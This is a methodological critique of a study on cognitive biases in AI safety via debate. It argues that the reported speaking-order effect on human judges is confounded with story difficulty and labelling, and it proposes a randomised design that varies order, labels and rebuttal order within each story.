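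People may show order effects too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One language-model debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The main experiment changed one side's rhetoric, for example by adding jargon or padding, and this moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

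Readers chose correctly 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Among the 72 readers whose debates had no added rhetoric, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. The paper describes this as a substantial order effect that is not confounded, because the side accusing the culprit spoke first in half of the stories.

However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions. The true side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a leprechaun's trophy. Comparing the two speaking orders therefore also means comparing two different pairs of stories. The table shows accuracy among the 242 readers whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

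| Story | True side spoke | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 66% |
| Trophy | Second | 51% |
| Briefcase | Second | 29% |

The trophy and briefcase stories differ by 22 points although their speaking order is the same. That gap is as large as the reported order effect, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the effect. The published p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if each reader were separate evidence about order. If the four stories are the units instead, there are six ways to choose which two have the true side first. Two of them produce a split as extreme as the observed one, with the two easiest stories in the same group, so the p-value is 1/3.

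The stories also differ in ways that could explain the gap. Of the 56 readers who mainly cited physical evidence, 53 had read the quarterback or necklace story. In the necklace story, readers who cited such evidence were right 85 per cent of the time, while the other readers were right 25 per cent of the time. The innocent suspect in each story was the one readers of the original mystery had most often blamed, so a majority for the wrong side is unsurprising in a hard story.

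As part of the researchers' checks, six language models judged the four debates that had no added rhetoric. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the opposite of the human pattern. Either order affects people and models in opposite ways, or different stories are hard for each.

Another result about speaking order has the same weakness. Readers chose the side with the added rhetoric 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second. But the first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect, so the gap would also appear if the first speakers happened to have the more plausible suspects. This objection doesn't apply to the 8.6-point effect of rhetoric, because the researchers added the rhetoric to each side of every story.

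The first speaker was also always labeled "Side A" and never spoke last. So even if the effect is real, it could come from the label, from speaking first or from speaking last. A better design would vary all three within each story.

1. Show half of each story's readers the true side first and the other half the true side second, with the wording unchanged. This is unusually easy with these debates, because the debaters wrote their rebuttals in reply to a fixed outline of the other side's case and never saw its actual words. The two speeches in each stage can therefore change places.
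2. In each order, call the first speaker "Side A" for half the readers and "Side B" for the rest.
3. In some versions, reverse the order only for the rebuttals, so that one side has both the first and the last word.
4. Assign readers to versions at random, calculate the effect of order separately for each story, and average these effects. A story's difficulty then cancels out.

More stories would help as well as more readers. With N readers, J stories and an order effect whose standard deviation across stories is τ, the standard error of the average effect is at most about

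√(1/N + τ²/J).

If τ is 15 percentage points, the standard error with 400 readers is 9 points for four stories and 6 points for twenty. A new set of debates, in which the debaters see each other's actual words, would show whether speaking first also changes what the two sides say.
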